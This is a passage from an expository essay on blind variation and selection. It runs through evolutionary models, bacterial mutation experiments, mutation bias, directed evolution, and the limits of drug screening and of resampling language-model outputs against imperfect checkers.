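The figure of 390 is not a realistic estimate of time. Wilf and Ewens got 1 in 40 by assuming that a population with a million births a year acquires about 250 new mutations in each gene annually, and that one in 10,000 is an improvement. A round is therefore a year, and the species would improve all its genes in about four centuries. The model leaves out the time a mutation takes to spread, and Wilf and Ewens acknowledge that many favourable mutations disappear by chance before spreading. Correcting for both would lengthen each round but would not bring back the exponential growth.

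Evolution has no target phrase, and neither Dawkins nor Arthur suggests that it does. The model shows only how long blind variation would take to reach something complex if every step towards it were an improvement. Only biological evidence can establish whether the steps towards an eye or an enzyme really were improvements.

### Slipping wheels

Arthur's conditions for cumulative selection are close to Campbell's variation, selection and retention. Arthur requires memory instead of retention, which means that a new state lasts about as long as the ones just before it. If each change were so large that nothing carried over from one state to the next, the search would be random guessing.

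A search can fail if it loses correct letters even occasionally. Suppose the wheels on Arthur's lock slip, so that each correct one has a 1% chance per second of spinning again. In the long run, 80% of the letters are right on average, and the whole phrase appears for about one second in every three minutes. If the chance of slipping is 10%, only 29% of the letters are right, and the phrase appears for about one second in every 100,000 years. Arthur calls the rate of slipping at which the search becomes effectively random the *error threshold*. A species whose genes mutated too often would lose its improvements in the same way.

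Filtering alone isn't cumulative selection either. Arthur's example is a cylinder with finer and finer meshes. If someone pours in beads of mixed sizes, only the smallest reach the bottom, but no bead gets smaller on the way. The chemist who tested the same compounds three times was filtering in the same way, and could find only what was already in the storeroom. To use cumulative selection, the chemist would have to make small changes to the compounds that passed and test the results.

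### When a near miss is worth nothing

Wilf and Ewens assume that every correct letter counts as an improvement. Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014) examine the opposite case in *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, which asks how long a population takes to discover a function that it doesn't have at all. A sequence that slightly resembles a working gene may do nothing, in which case natural selection doesn't favour it over any other useless sequence.

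In the simplest model, a sequence works if it differs from an ideal one in no more than a certain share of its letters, and all other sequences are equally useless. Outside the region of working sequences, the population wanders at random, one mutation at a time. The average time to find the region grows exponentially with sequence length, unless the region is wide enough to include typical random sequences.

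This is true even if the population starts only a few mutations outside the region, because most random mutations there lead away from it. Suppose 990 of a gene's 1,000 DNA letters match the ideal. A random mutation has a 99% chance of changing a matching letter to a wrong one. It has a 1% chance of hitting a wrong letter, and then only a one-in-three chance of correcting it, because the letter could change to any of three others. A mutation is therefore about 300 times as likely to lead away from the ideal as towards it.

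Chatterjee and colleagues also considered whether many populations searching at once would help. They proved that if one search takes exponential time, a polynomial number of independent searches is very unlikely to succeed in polynomial time. *Polynomial* here means growing only as a fixed power of the sequence's length, such as its square or cube. Recombination, the mixing of genes from different parents, speeds up the search by at most a factor proportional to the sequence's length. Even many randomly scattered targets, each surrounded by a slope of increasing fitness, may not be enough, because the population first has to find a slope.

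They propose a *regeneration process* as the solution. Cells sometimes duplicate a gene by accident, leaving a spare copy that can mutate while the original does its job. If the gene is only a few mutations away from one with a useful new function, each duplication starts another search near that target. Most of these searches drift away and fail, but new ones keep starting until one succeeds.

Suppose the gene has 1,000 letters and is three mutations short of the new function. The chance that its next three mutations are the right ones is 6/3,000³, or about 1 in 4.5 billion. Doubling the gene's length would make those odds only eight times worse, but it would make the odds of guessing the whole sequence at random about 10^602 times worse.

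The regeneration process works only if evolution has already solved a similar problem, so it can't explain the first genes. It could explain many later ones, and it fits the old observation that evolution modifies existing parts more often than it creates new ones. Chatterjee and colleagues suggest testing this by disabling a protein with a few mutations in its gene, then seeing whether many short searches from that starting point restore the protein's function where a single long one doesn't.

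These results don't contradict those of Wilf and Ewens, because in their model selection favors every correct letter, while in this one it favors none until nearly all are right. Real genes lie somewhere between these two cases. The speed of evolution depends on where they lie, which neither model measures.

### The fluctuation test

Both models also rest on the assumption that mutations are blind. Biologists who first tried to test this with bacteria found it surprisingly hard. When a virus attacks a culture, the cloudy liquid clears as the bacteria die. Hours or days later it often turns cloudy again, because a few resistant bacteria have survived and multiplied. Some investigators thought the virus had made these few resistant. Others thought chance mutations had made them resistant before the virus attacked. Testing the survivors again can't settle the question, because their offspring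 are resistant either way.

In *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*, Luria and Delbrück (1943) started many separate cultures of the bacterium *E. coli*, each from 50 to 500 cells. When the cultures were fully grown, they spread the bacteria on plates covered with virus and counted the colonies that appeared.

If the virus causes resistance, each bacterium has the same tiny chance of becoming resistant when the virus arrives, so the counts of resistant bacteria should differ little between cultures. Their variance (the average squared distance from the mean) should equal their mean. If resistance comes from earlier mutations, the counts should vary widely, because a mutation ten doublings before the end leaves 1,024 resistant bacteria and one at the last division leaves only one. Luria and Delbrück compared this to a slot machine, which usually returns less than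 its average and occasionally pays out a jackpot. At first they could not get the same counts from day to day, and only later realised that this variation was evidence of earlier mutations.

In one experiment, they plated 87 complete cultures:

| Resistant bacteria in the culture | Number of cultures |
|---|---|
| 0 | 29 |
| 1 to 5 | 29 |
| 6 to 50 | 18 |
| 51 to 200 | 7 |
| 201 to 500 | 4 |

The cultures had a mean of 28.6 resistant bacteria, with a variance of 6,431, and a third had none. If the virus had caused the resistance, nearly every culture would have had between about 13 and 45 resistant bacteria, and the chance of a given culture having none would have been less than one in a trillion.

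Careless plating could also have made the counts vary, so Luria and Delbrück took repeated samples from a single culture, where the variance should equal the mean under either hypothesis. In three such trials, the variance was 15 for a mean of 16.7, 27 for a mean of 51.4, and 3.8 for a mean of 3.3.

The share of empty cultures also gives the mutation rate. If the cultures average *m* mutations each, a share e^(−*m*) of them should have none. One third had none, so *m* was 1.1. Each culture had grown to about 240 million bacteria, which works out at about three mutations per billion divisions.

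The experiment compared only two explanations, either that all the resistance came from mutations before exposure to the virus or that the virus caused all of it. Textbooks tend to leave out this limit, which Holmes, Ghafari and colleagues (2017) point out in *Luria-Delbrück, revisited*. They used computer simulations to fit a third explanation, in which both processes occur. The original data decisively reject the idea that the virus caused all the resistance. But after a penalty for its extra parameter, the mixed explanation fits about as well as mutation alone. Neither fits one of the two largest experiments closely, so something else may have affected the counts.

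A mixture can occur in practice, because many bacteria have an immune system called CRISPR, which stores pieces of a virus's DNA and uses them to recognise the virus later. Their descendants inherit the stored pieces, so exposure to a virus can give bacteria a heritable defence against it. Greenspan and Kukan (2024), in *Historical Highlight*, note that about half of bacteria are thought to have such a system, and that the strain Luria and Delbrück used happened to lack a working one. With a different strain, the result might have been much harder to interpret. Luria and Delbrück claimed to have proved their conclusion only for this bacterium and virus, and left open whether it was a general rule.

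### Bacteria on velvet

The fluctuation test gives statistical evidence of earlier mutations. *Replica Plating and Indirect Selection of Bacterial Mutants* (Lederberg and Lederberg, 1952) describes a way to isolate the mutants themselves. The Lederbergs grew *E. coli* into a continuous film on a virus-free plate, then pressed the plate against sterile velvet, whose fibres picked up bacteria from every part of the film. They pressed the velvet onto several virus-coated plates, so that each received bacteria in the same pattern.

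If the virus caused resistance, resistant colonies should have appeared in different places on each copy. In several experiments, at least half of the resistant colonies, and often nearly all, appeared in the same places. The bacteria at those places must already have been resistant on the original plate.

The Lederbergs then went back to the plate without virus, took bacteria from a spot that matched a resistant colony, and grew them in broth. Most of these bacteria were still ordinary ones from around the spot, but the share of resistant ones was about a hundred times higher than before. After about four rounds of this, resistant bacteria formed separate colonies, though neither they nor their ancestors had ever been exposed to the virus. The Lederbergs did this twice and grew both lines for about another hundred generations. They then tested 886 colonies from one line and 447 from the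 other, and all were resistant. They got the same result with the antibiotic streptomycin, though it took six rounds because resistance to it is much rarer.

This proves that resistance can arise without any influence from what it protects against, though not that it always does. Some colonies appeared on only one copy, perhaps because the velvet transferred only a fraction of the cells.

Biologists have continued to look for exceptions. John Cairns and colleagues later claimed that bacteria could choose which mutations to produce. In *Population Genetic Considerations Regarding Evidence for Biased Mutation Rates in Arabidopsis thaliana*, Charlesworth and Jensen (2022) write that the data have repeatedly contradicted claims that mutations are more likely to occur when selection favours them. Researchers still use velvet to test such claims. *Gene amplification mutations originate prior to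 selective stress in Acinetobacter baylyi* (2022) describes stamping bacteria onto three plates where only mutants could grow, and concludes that the mutations came before the stress.

### Loaded dice

A more recent dispute concerns where in the genome mutations happen. In *Mutation bias reflects natural selection in Arabidopsis thaliana*, Monroe, Srikant and colleagues (2022) studied a small flowering plant. To catch mutations before natural selection could remove them, they grew each generation of a line from a single, randomly chosen seed. They reported 58% fewer mutations inside genes than in the DNA nearby, and 37% fewer in essential genes than in others. They proposed that certain chemical marks on the DNA and its packaging, which are common in important genes, attract the cell's repair machinery. They compared mutation to loaded dice that seldom roll low numbers, and presented the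 finding as a challenge to the view that mutation has no direction.

*Mutation bias and adaptation in bacteria* (2023) reports that critics found many of the supposed mutations were sequencing errors, which are more common in some parts of the genome than in others. In an *Author Correction* (2023), Monroe and colleagues reported that their code had mapped some data twice in one of several data sets, which may have increased the errors there. They maintain that errors alone can't explain the pattern.

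Monroe and colleagues also had evidence from wild plants, whose genes contain fewer rare variants than the surrounding DNA. They argued that selection against harmful mutations would have produced more rare variants, so a low mutation rate must explain the shortage. Charlesworth and Jensen showed that selection can produce the same pattern even if mutation rates are equal everywhere. Strong enough selection removes most harmful variants before anyone can sample them, so few are found even as rare variants.

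The newest test is *The importance of genes does not predict their mutation rate* (Radrizzani and Hurst, 2026), which uses more than 3,500 mutations in *E. coli* as well as data from yeast. Essential genes and genes for abundant proteins did not have lower mutation rates in either species. Highly active genes may have had slightly lower rates in *E. coli*, but not in yeast. This is evidence against a general rule that important genes mutate less, but it doesn't settle the matter for plants. Radrizzani and Hurst acknowledge that critics who reanalysed the plant data using only the most reliable mutations had too few left to detect much. *Exploring the Relationship Between Gene Expression and Low-Frequency Somatic Mutations in Arabidopsis* (2024) cites several other studies that found fewer mutations in plants' coding sequences.

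Even if Monroe and colleagues are right, their plants are not producing the mutations they need. The repair machinery responds to a chemical mark on the gene, and the mark is the same whether a mutation would help or harm. If the climate changed and the plant needed a new version of an essential gene, the machinery would repair the helpful mutation as readily as any other. Charlesworth and Jensen similarly argue that a lower mutation rate in a gene reduces both helpful and harmful mutations, so it is unclear how the bias could make helpful ones more common relative to harmful ones.

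However, it could do so across the genome as a whole. If 100 mutations arose in essential genes, 90 of them harmful, and 100 arose elsewhere, 30 of them harmful, then 60% would be harmful overall. If repair then removed 37 of the mutations in essential genes, regardless of their effects, the share would fall to 53%. On Kronfeldner's scale, where zero means that candidates are produced independently of their merits, such a plant would be slightly above zero. Selection could have produced this bias without foresight, by favouring ancestors that repaired their essential genes more thoroughly.

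### Variants that turn up often

Mutation is biased in other ways, and a bias can affect what evolution finds even if it is unrelated to whether mutations are useful. *E. coli* mutations more often swap a DNA letter for the chemically similar one (a *transition*) than for either of the other two (a *transversion*). If all swaps were equally likely, a third of single-letter mutations would be transitions, but in *E. coli* about 54% are. Sane, Parveen and Agashe (2025), in *Mutation bias alters the distribution of fitness effects of mutations*, engineered strains whose mutations ranged from 97% transitions to 98% transversions.

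*Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* (2026) reports that *E. coli* strains biased towards the mutations the species normally produces less often had more beneficial mutations available, while strains that exaggerated the normal bias had up to ten times fewer. Ordinary *E. coli* has been producing transitions, the type of mutation it favors, for a very long time and has already kept many of the beneficial ones. Similarly, a thief who prefers codes containing a seven and has tried them all would do better to try codes without one.

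A much stronger bias comes from the way genes produce shapes. RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, folds on itself, and different sequences can fold into the same shape. Some shapes have many more sequences than others, so random mutations produce them far more often. Martin and colleagues describe a result for RNA molecules 126 letters long, which can fold into about 10^12 shapes when the folds are classified coarsely. A database of working RNA from living things contains 68 of these shapes, and all 68 are among the 96 that random sequences produce most often.

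If evolution had sampled all possible shapes evenly, any one natural shape would have had about a 1 in 10 billion chance of being in the top 96. Dingle, Ghaddar and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace* that this bias in the shapes that mutation supplies is the main reason nature uses some RNA shapes and not others. *Random and Natural Non-Coding RNA Have Similar Structural Motif Patterns* (2023) extends the comparison to molecules of up to 400 letters, where random and natural shapes are still very similar overall.

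Martin and colleagues note that a random sequence would still be unlikely to do any particular job, and that selection was necessary for every RNA in the database. Evolution could find the shape with almost no searching, but it needed selection to find the exact letters that make the molecule useful.

A common variant can even take over before a fitter one. Martin and colleagues studied Dawkins's *biomorphs*, branching figures that a computer draws from nine whole numbers, which act as genes. They drew all 46,118,408 figures within a fixed range of gene values and found that simple figures appeared far more often than complicated ones. They then simulated populations that could improve in two ways, one common and the other rare but fitter. The common improvement took over first across a range of fitness values.

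The reason is mostly timing. If one improvement turns up every hundred generations and another every 100,000, the first will usually have spread through the population long before the second appears, and the second then has to compete with it. Natural selection can act only on variants that arise, so a trait's survival is evidence that it worked better than the alternatives that turned up, but only weak evidence that nothing better was possible. Dawkins met the same difficulty when he tried to breed an insect-shaped figure a second time, because the short routes to it were a tiny fraction of all the routes he could have taken.

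### Proteins from random sequences

Cumulative selection needs a starting point, and some functions are common enough that random sampling alone can provide one. Chatterjee and colleagues cite David Bartel and Jack Szostak, who isolated a new *ribozyme*, an RNA molecule that speeds up a chemical reaction, from a large pool of random sequences.

Anthony Keefe and Szostak did something similar with proteins in *Functional proteins from a random-sequence library* (2001). They made about six trillion proteins, each with a stretch of 80 random amino acids, and attached every protein to the RNA that encoded it. To find proteins that bind ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy, they passed the mixture over a material with ATP fixed to it and washed away whatever didn't stick. They then copied the RNA from the rest and used it to make more protein for the next round.

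One round would not have been enough, because some useless proteins stick by accident. If each round favoured real binders by a factor of 100, binders that started at 1 in 100 billion would need six rounds to outnumber the rest by ten to one. Keefe and Szostak found four families of ATP-binding proteins, unrelated to one another or to any known natural protein. They estimated that about 1 in 100 billion random proteins of this kind binds ATP comparably well.

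There are about 10^104 possible sequences of 80 amino acids, but a random sample of about 300 billion has a 95% chance of including a binder. That is far too many to test one at a time, but a test that handles trillions of molecules in a tube can cover them. Binding is a fairly simple task, however, and proteins that carry out a complicated reaction are probably much rarer.

For harder tasks, chemists usually start with a natural enzyme and improve it. This is called *directed evolution*, although the mutations are random and the chemist controls only the test. Keqin Chen and Frances Arnold demonstrated it early on in *Tuning the activity of an enzyme for unusual environments* (1993). They wanted subtilisin, an enzyme that breaks down proteins, to work in an organic solvent where the natural version performs badly. They introduced random mutations into its gene, let bacteria make the resulting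 enzymes, tested these in the solvent, and used the best as the parent of the next generation. A variant from the third generation was 256 times as effective in the solvent as the original. Arnold shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this line of work.

The improved enzyme differed from the natural one by ten mutations. Subtilisin is a chain of 275 amino acids, and each could change to any of 19 others, so there are 5,225 possible single changes but more than 10^30 ways to make ten changes at once. Chen and Arnold didn't have to search all those combinations because a few changes at a time improved the enzyme enough for their test to detect.

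## What happens when the test is a poor guide to the truth?

Chen and Arnold tested each enzyme in the solvent where they wanted it to work, so their test measured almost exactly what they cared about. Few searchers can do this. A drug company wants to know whether a compound will cure people, but it can't give a million compounds to patients, so it tries them on a purified protein or on mice. A compound can pass those tests every time and still not cure people.

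### Errors that come back

JCGM, the committee behind the international vocabulary of measurement, defines *random error* as the part of measurement error that varies unpredictably across repeated measurements, and *systematic error* as the part that stays constant or varies predictably. If a useless compound passes the chemist's test because of a speck of dirt on the dish, the error is random, and the compound will probably fail next time. If it passes because its tint distorts the instrument's reading, the error is systematic, and the compound will pass again, even if the chemist tests a fresh sample.

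Suppose again that 10 of the chemist's 1,000 compounds kill the bacterium and pass the test every time, and that 5% of the useless compounds pass the first test. In one version of the example, that 5% all pass by luck. In the other, 2% of the useless compounds have a tint that makes them pass every time, and another 3% pass the first test by luck.

| Passes | Share true if every false pass is luck | Share true if 2% of false compounds always pass |
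|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% |
| 2 | 80% | 33% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 33.5% |
| Any number | approaches 100% | never above 33.6% |

After a few rounds, only the ten good compounds and about twenty tinted ones are left, and further rounds eliminate none of them. However many times a compound passes, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 100/2, or 50, so the test can never supply more than about 5.6 bits of evidence.

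A different test can supply more information. If it passes all ten good compounds but only 5% of the tinted ones, about one tinted compound is left, so about 91% of the remaining compounds are good.

### Molecules that clump

Chemists have measured this kind of error. *A high-throughput screen for aggregation-based inhibition in a large compound library* (2007) reports tests of 70,563 molecules against beta-lactamase, an enzyme that lets bacteria destroy penicillin. The screen found 1,274 molecules that blocked the enzyme, but at least 1,204 did so only because they had clumped together, and such clumps block enzymes indiscriminately. The researchers discovered this by adding detergent, which breaks up the clumps.

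The clumping molecules made up 1.7% of the library, close to the 2% in the chemist's example. Repeating the original test would not have exposed them. The researchers had already tested every molecule at seven or more concentrations, and when they bought new samples of 31 of the molecules and retested them, 29 behaved as before.

*Comprehensive mechanistic analysis of hits from high-throughput and docking screens against beta-lactamase* (2008) follows up on the other 70. Twenty-five belonged to penicillin's chemical family, 12 react with many proteins, and 33 either clumped after all or gave results that nobody could reproduce. None was a new molecule that bound specifically and reversibly to this enzyme.

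Hu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *A Collection of Useful Nuisance Compounds (CONS) for Interrogation of Bioassay Integrity*, point out that mass screening concentrates nuisance compounds, which produce misleading signals, because it keeps whatever gives a convincing signal. They have assembled a plate of more than a hundred known nuisance compounds so that a laboratory can find out which ones mislead a new test before relying on it.

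### Trying until something passes

Programmers face the same limit when they have a language model generate answers until one passes a check. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had models repeatedly write short programs, kept those that passed a standard set of tests, and found that some of these failed a much larger set. More attempts don't make a wrong program less likely to pass, so accuracy has a ceiling no matter how much computing time is available. For some weaker models, this ceiling was lower than a strong model's accuracy on its first try.

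Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for the ceiling. Let *a* be the chance that an attempt is right and passes, and *s* the chance that it passes at all. If the programmer makes *N* attempts and picks at random from those that pass, the chance of ending up with a right answer is:

(*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*)

As the number of attempts grows, the second factor approaches 1. The first factor, *a*/*s*, is the positive predictive value, which doesn't depend on the number of attempts. If 1% of attempts are right and always pass, and 2% of the wrong ones also pass, *a*/*s* is 0.01/0.0298, or about 34%, the same as in the chemist's case.

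In practice, answers that take more attempts to find are also less reliable. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked human experts to recheck a model's answers to mathematics problems that an automatic checker had passed. The experts rejected 28% of the answers that took two attempts, 35% of those that took three or four, and 49% of those that took five to eight.

A longer wait made no difference with the worn lock, but that example involved only one lock, and mathematics problems vary in difficulty. Suppose the checker passes every right answer and 2% of wrong ones. On an easy problem, where half of the attempts are right, an answer passes after about two attempts and is right 98% of the time. On a hard problem, where 1% of attempts are right, an answer passes after about 34 attempts and is right 34% of the time. A long wait therefore suggests that the problem is hard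 and the answer is less likely to be right.

Stroebl and colleagues also considered the harm done by wrong programs. If a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best policy for all four models they examined was to give up after five attempts or fewer, even if attempts were free.

Adding more checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems, each judged by eight language models, and a third of the answers were accepted by at least six of them. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of one raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 51% to 53% and the share of right answers accepted from 93% to 96%, so it made almost no difference to the final results. On a set of science questions, the same change cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised final success by up to 4.8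 percentage points. A majority vote reinforces the most common judgement, so it removes a mistake only when most judges don't make it.

The false positive rate also depends on the generator, and a stronger model's mistakes can be harder to catch. In Iyengar's comparison of 17 models, the standard tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o, a much stronger model from 2024 that made fewer mistakes.

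### A chain of imperfect tests

Most tests are neither right nor wrong in such a simple way. They rank candidates, and the ranking matches the truth to some degree. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, built a model of drug discovery around this. A company starts with *A* compounds that would eventually win approval and *U* that would not. It puts them through laboratory screening, then tests in animals, then trials in patients. Each stage multiplies the odds:

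odds at the end = (*A*/*U*) × (power₁/false positive rate₁) × (power₂/false positive rate₂) × (power₃/false positive rate₃)

This is the odds form of Bayes' theorem, applied three times. If one compound in 10,000 is good and each stage has a likelihood ratio of 16, 29% of the compounds that pass all three stages are good, compared with only 0.6% if each ratio is 4. To account for errors that the stages share, the rates for each later stage have to be those for compounds that passed the earlier ones.

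Scannell and Bosley then asked what determines these ratios. They define a test's *predictive validity* as how closely its ranking of candidates would match their ranking on what the company wants to know, given samples large enough to eliminate luck. They measure it as a correlation, from 0 for a useless test to 1 for a perfect one, and assume that both the test scores and the true values follow bell curves. The company keeps only compounds that score above a threshold. A higher threshold means testing more compounds for each one kept, so the threshold also represents brute force in the model.

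Their main result is that raising the correlation by 0.1 can help as much as testing ten or even a hundred times as many compounds. They suspect that most people in drug discovery would consider a difference of 0.1 too small to notice. When the correlation is very low, testing more compounds hardly improves the quality of those that pass.

Using several weak tests in a row is a poor substitute for using one good test. In one of their examples, a tenth of compounds are good and each test passes its top-scoring tenth. A single test with a correlation of 0.9 with the truth finds one good compound for every 14 screened. Three tests in a row, each with a correlation of 0.6 with the truth and with each other, find one for every 70, and a smaller share of the compounds that pass all three are good.

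A second test can even make the survivors worse if its results closely match those of the first but have little to do with the truth. If a compound's tint slightly distorts the first test and almost completely determines the result of the second, requiring compounds to pass both mostly selects for tint, so agreement between two tests doesn't guarantee that either is good.

### More candidates or a better test

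The bell-curve model gives a simple rule for the candidate with the highest score. If *ρ* is the correlation and we measure both scores and true values in standard deviations from the average:

expected true value of the top scorer = *ρ* × expected top score

The expected top score is the one for the best of *N* worthless candidates, about 3.85 for ten thousand and 4.86 for a million. Multiplying by the correlation gives these expected true values:

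| Candidates tested | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.4 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 2.26 |
| 10,000 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 3.47 |
| 1 million | 1.46 | 1.95 | 4.38 |
| 100 million | 1.71 | 2.28 | 5.14 |

If a test's correlation with the truth is 0.4, the top scorer among ten thousand candidates is expected to be slightly better than the top scorer among a million on a test with a correlation of 0.3. Testing a hundred times as many candidates raises the top score by only 26%, while the better test raises the correlation by 33%. The worse test would need about four million candidates to match the better one. With a correlation of 0.9, testing a hundred candidates should give a better result than testing a hundred million at 0.3.

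These are averages, and individual results vary widely. At such low correlations, the true value of the top scorer has a standard deviation of more than 0.9. If the two searches were run side by side, the smaller one would find the better compound only slightly more than half the time, so its main advantage is that it takes one hundredth of the work.

### The optimizer's curse

The top scorer in the search of a million compounds is 4.86 standard deviations above average on the test but, at a correlation of 0.3, only 1.46 above average in truth. Anyone who expects it to stand out as much in patients as it did in the laboratory will be disappointed. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that this happens even when every estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average, because the highest estimate tends to belong to a candidate whose error was in its favour.

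In their simplest example, three projects are all worth nothing, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so whoever chooses that project should expect it to fall short of its estimate by 0.85. With thirty worthless projects, the expected shortfall is about 2.

The curse is milder when the projects really differ. If their true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, and if they are three standard deviations apart, it is 0.07. The original paper gave 0.22 for the one-standard-deviation case, but Smith and Winkler explained in a 2007 correction that a mistake in their simulation had understated the disappointment.

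A wider search increases the gap between the top scorer's test result and its expected true value. At a correlation of 0.3, the gap is 1.8 standard deviations for a hundred candidates, 2.7 for ten thousand and 3.4 for a million. But the expected true value also rises, and the top scorer is still the best choice if all the estimates are equally reliable.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to use Bayes' theorem to pull each estimate towards the average for candidates of its kind, with less reliable estimates pulled more strongly. Suppose projects of a certain type are worth zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Project A's estimated value is 4, with a standard error of 2, and project B's is 2, with a standard error of 1. After the correction, A's estimate shrinks to a fifth of its size, or 0.8, and B's to half, or 1.0, so B is the better choice. As with base rates, the correction requires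 some knowledge of what candidates are usually like.

### Rabbits and soil

Crude searches have succeeded when the test was close to the goal. In 1909 Sahachiro Hata, working in Paul Ehrlich's laboratory in Frankfurt, tested a series of arsenic compounds on rabbits infected with syphilis. Compound 606 cured them, and within about a year doctors were giving it to patients as Salvarsan. Ehrlich's chemists were varying an arsenic compound they already knew could kill other parasites, so the search was not entirely blind, but they had no theory to predict which variant would cure syphilis.

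In the 1940s, Selman Waksman's laboratory at Rutgers grew microbes from soil and looked for any that stopped other bacteria from growing. In 1943 Albert Schatz found one that produced streptomycin, which became the first effective antibiotic for tuberculosis.

These tests had high predictive validity because the microbe in the rabbit or the dish was much the same as the one making people ill. They could still mislead, because a chemical that kills bacteria can also harm the patient. Waksman's laboratory had earlier found actinomycin, which stopped bacteria very effectively but was too poisonous to use as an antibiotic.

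Scannell and Bosley think the same explanation applies to much of the mid-twentieth century, when some drug research amounted to trying compounds on patients. Researchers tested few compounds, understood little about how they worked and often designed their experiments badly. But they observed how people responded, which was what they wanted to predict.

Many other diseases have no test that good. In 2008, *Risk in CNS drug discovery* rated the animal models for Parkinson's disease as relatively good at predicting which drugs would work in people, and those for Alzheimer's as poor.

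### Why drugs became more expensive to find

Scannell and Bosley designed their model to explain a puzzling decline in the productivity of drug research. From 1950 to 2010, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research halved about every nine years, so the research cost of each new drug rose almost a hundredfold. This pattern is called Eroom's law, which is "Moore" spelled backwards, after Moore's law on the steady improvement of computer chips.

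Meanwhile, search tools improved. During the 1980s and 1990s, the number of compounds a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold. The cost of testing a library of compounds against a protein has fallen tenfold since the mid-1990s, and DNA sequencing is more than a billion times faster than it was in the 1970s. If the capacity for brute-force search were the main constraint, drugs should have become cheaper to find.

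Scannell and Bosley suggest that predictive validity fell. A good model of a disease soon leads to good treatments, after which researchers have little reason to use it. They move on to untreated diseases, many of which remain untreated because the models for them are poor. The average validity of the models in use therefore falls, even if no individual model gets worse. Scannell and Bosley also suspect that companies became too enthusiastic about testing compounds on single proteins, partly because managers can count the compounds tested but can only guess at a test's validity.

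Drug approvals began to recover around 2012. Scannell and Bosley attribute the recovery to drugs for certain cancers and rare diseases with simple genetic causes, where a test on one protein may resemble the disease quite closely.

### Doubts about the drug model

The model shows that a modest fall in validity could have cancelled out huge gains in efficiency, but it contains no measurements that show validity fell. It also allows for another explanation, because a higher standard for approval makes good compounds rarer and so lowers the success rate of the same tests. Scannell and Bosley criticise the popular theory that researchers have already picked the "low-hanging fruit". They say it risks judging how high the fruit hangs by how hard it was to pick. Their own theory runs a similar risk if the only evidence that a test had low validity is that the drugs it selected failed.

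Comparing a 0.1 increase in correlation with a tenfold increase in testing also ignores cost. A company can buy more robots to test more compounds, but it may have no way to improve a mouse model of Alzheimer's disease at any price. In that case, more testing could still be the best use of its money.

The results also depend on the use of bell curves. Scannell and Bosley tried other distributions and got results that were sometimes identical, often similar and sometimes different. With bell curves, a wider search always improves the expected winner, if only slightly, but this is not true of every kind of error. Suppose one compound in 10,000 makes the instrument give an enormous reading, regardless of the compound's true value. A search of 100 compounds will probably include none of these, and at a correlation of 0.3 its winner has an expected true value of about 0.75. A search of 100,000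 will almost certainly include at least one, and the winner will then be one of them, with an expected true value of zero.

The greatest practical difficulty is that nobody can measure a model's validity accurately in advance. Researchers would need to test about 600 compounds in both the model and people to tell a correlation of 0.4 from one of 0.3 with 80% power at the 5% significance threshold, but Scannell and Bosley estimate that only about 1,000 approved drugs exist for all diseases combined. They concede that estimates of validity are educated guesses even for well-studied diseases. By the time a disease has enough drugs to calibrate a model, researchers have less reason to look for another drug.

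They recommend that experienced scientists trust their own judgement of a model's validity, even if that means screening a tenth as many compounds. They also want researchers to check models against diseases that already have effective drugs. *Evaluation of animal models of neurobehavioral disorders* identifies a drawback of relying too heavily on such checks: a model chosen because it recognises existing drugs may miss one that works in a new way.

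## Does unguided search ever do better than guided search?

A theory about a disease can steer a drug company away from compounds that work, just as a poor animal model can. Even so, most people would rather have a theory than search blindly. *Hypothesis-Limited Research*, a 1999 editorial in *Genome Research*, states that science students learn to devise a hypothesis and then design experiments to test it. On that view, collecting data without a hypothesis is wasteful.

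Whether unguided search is wasteful depends on how good the hypotheses are. Suppose that one gene in 100 affects a disease, but one in ten does on a biologist's list of candidates. The list has an *enrichment* of 10, meaning that genes affecting the disease are ten times as common on the list as among all genes. A list with an enrichment of 1 is no better than a random selection, and a list with an enrichment below 1 is worse. Researchers seldom know the enrichment of their own lists, because they don't test the candidates they left out. In a few fields, people have now tested both the listed candidates and the ones left out.

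### Eighteen genes for depression

Twin studies suggest that genes account for about 37% of the variation in how prone people are to depression. In the 1990s, researchers could afford to test only a few genetic variants at a time, so they chose *candidate genes*, which seemed likely to matter. The favourite was the gene for the serotonin transporter, a protein that carries the chemical messenger serotonin back into nerve cells. A stretch of DNA that helps control this gene comes in a long and a short version, which made it easy to measure. In the early 2000s, Avshalom Caspi and colleagues reported that stressful events were more strongly linked to depression in people with the short version. By 2018, their paper had more than 8,000 citations.

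In 2019 a group of geneticists tested 18 genes that had each appeared in at least ten studies of depression. Their samples ranged from 62,138 to 443,264 people, depending on the measure of depression. For 16 of the genes, most earlier studies had focused on one variant, so they tested those variants individually. They used a lenient significance threshold of 0.05/16, or about 0.003, which corrected for the number of variants but not for the number of measures.

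Only one variant passed, on one measure, in about 120 tests. Chance alone would produce 0.4 such results on average. No variant measurably changed how strongly trauma or poverty was linked to depression, so Caspi's finding did not hold up either. As a set, the 18 genes were no more strongly linked to depression than other genes.

Defenders of candidate genes had argued that large studies measure depression too crudely, often with a questionnaire. The geneticists therefore simulated much worse data, with half of the diagnoses and half of the trauma records set at random. Even then, their samples were so large that they would almost certainly have detected any effect that a study of 1,000 people had at least an even chance of finding. Their real data were also good enough to show that childhood abuse raised the odds of depression by about 66%.

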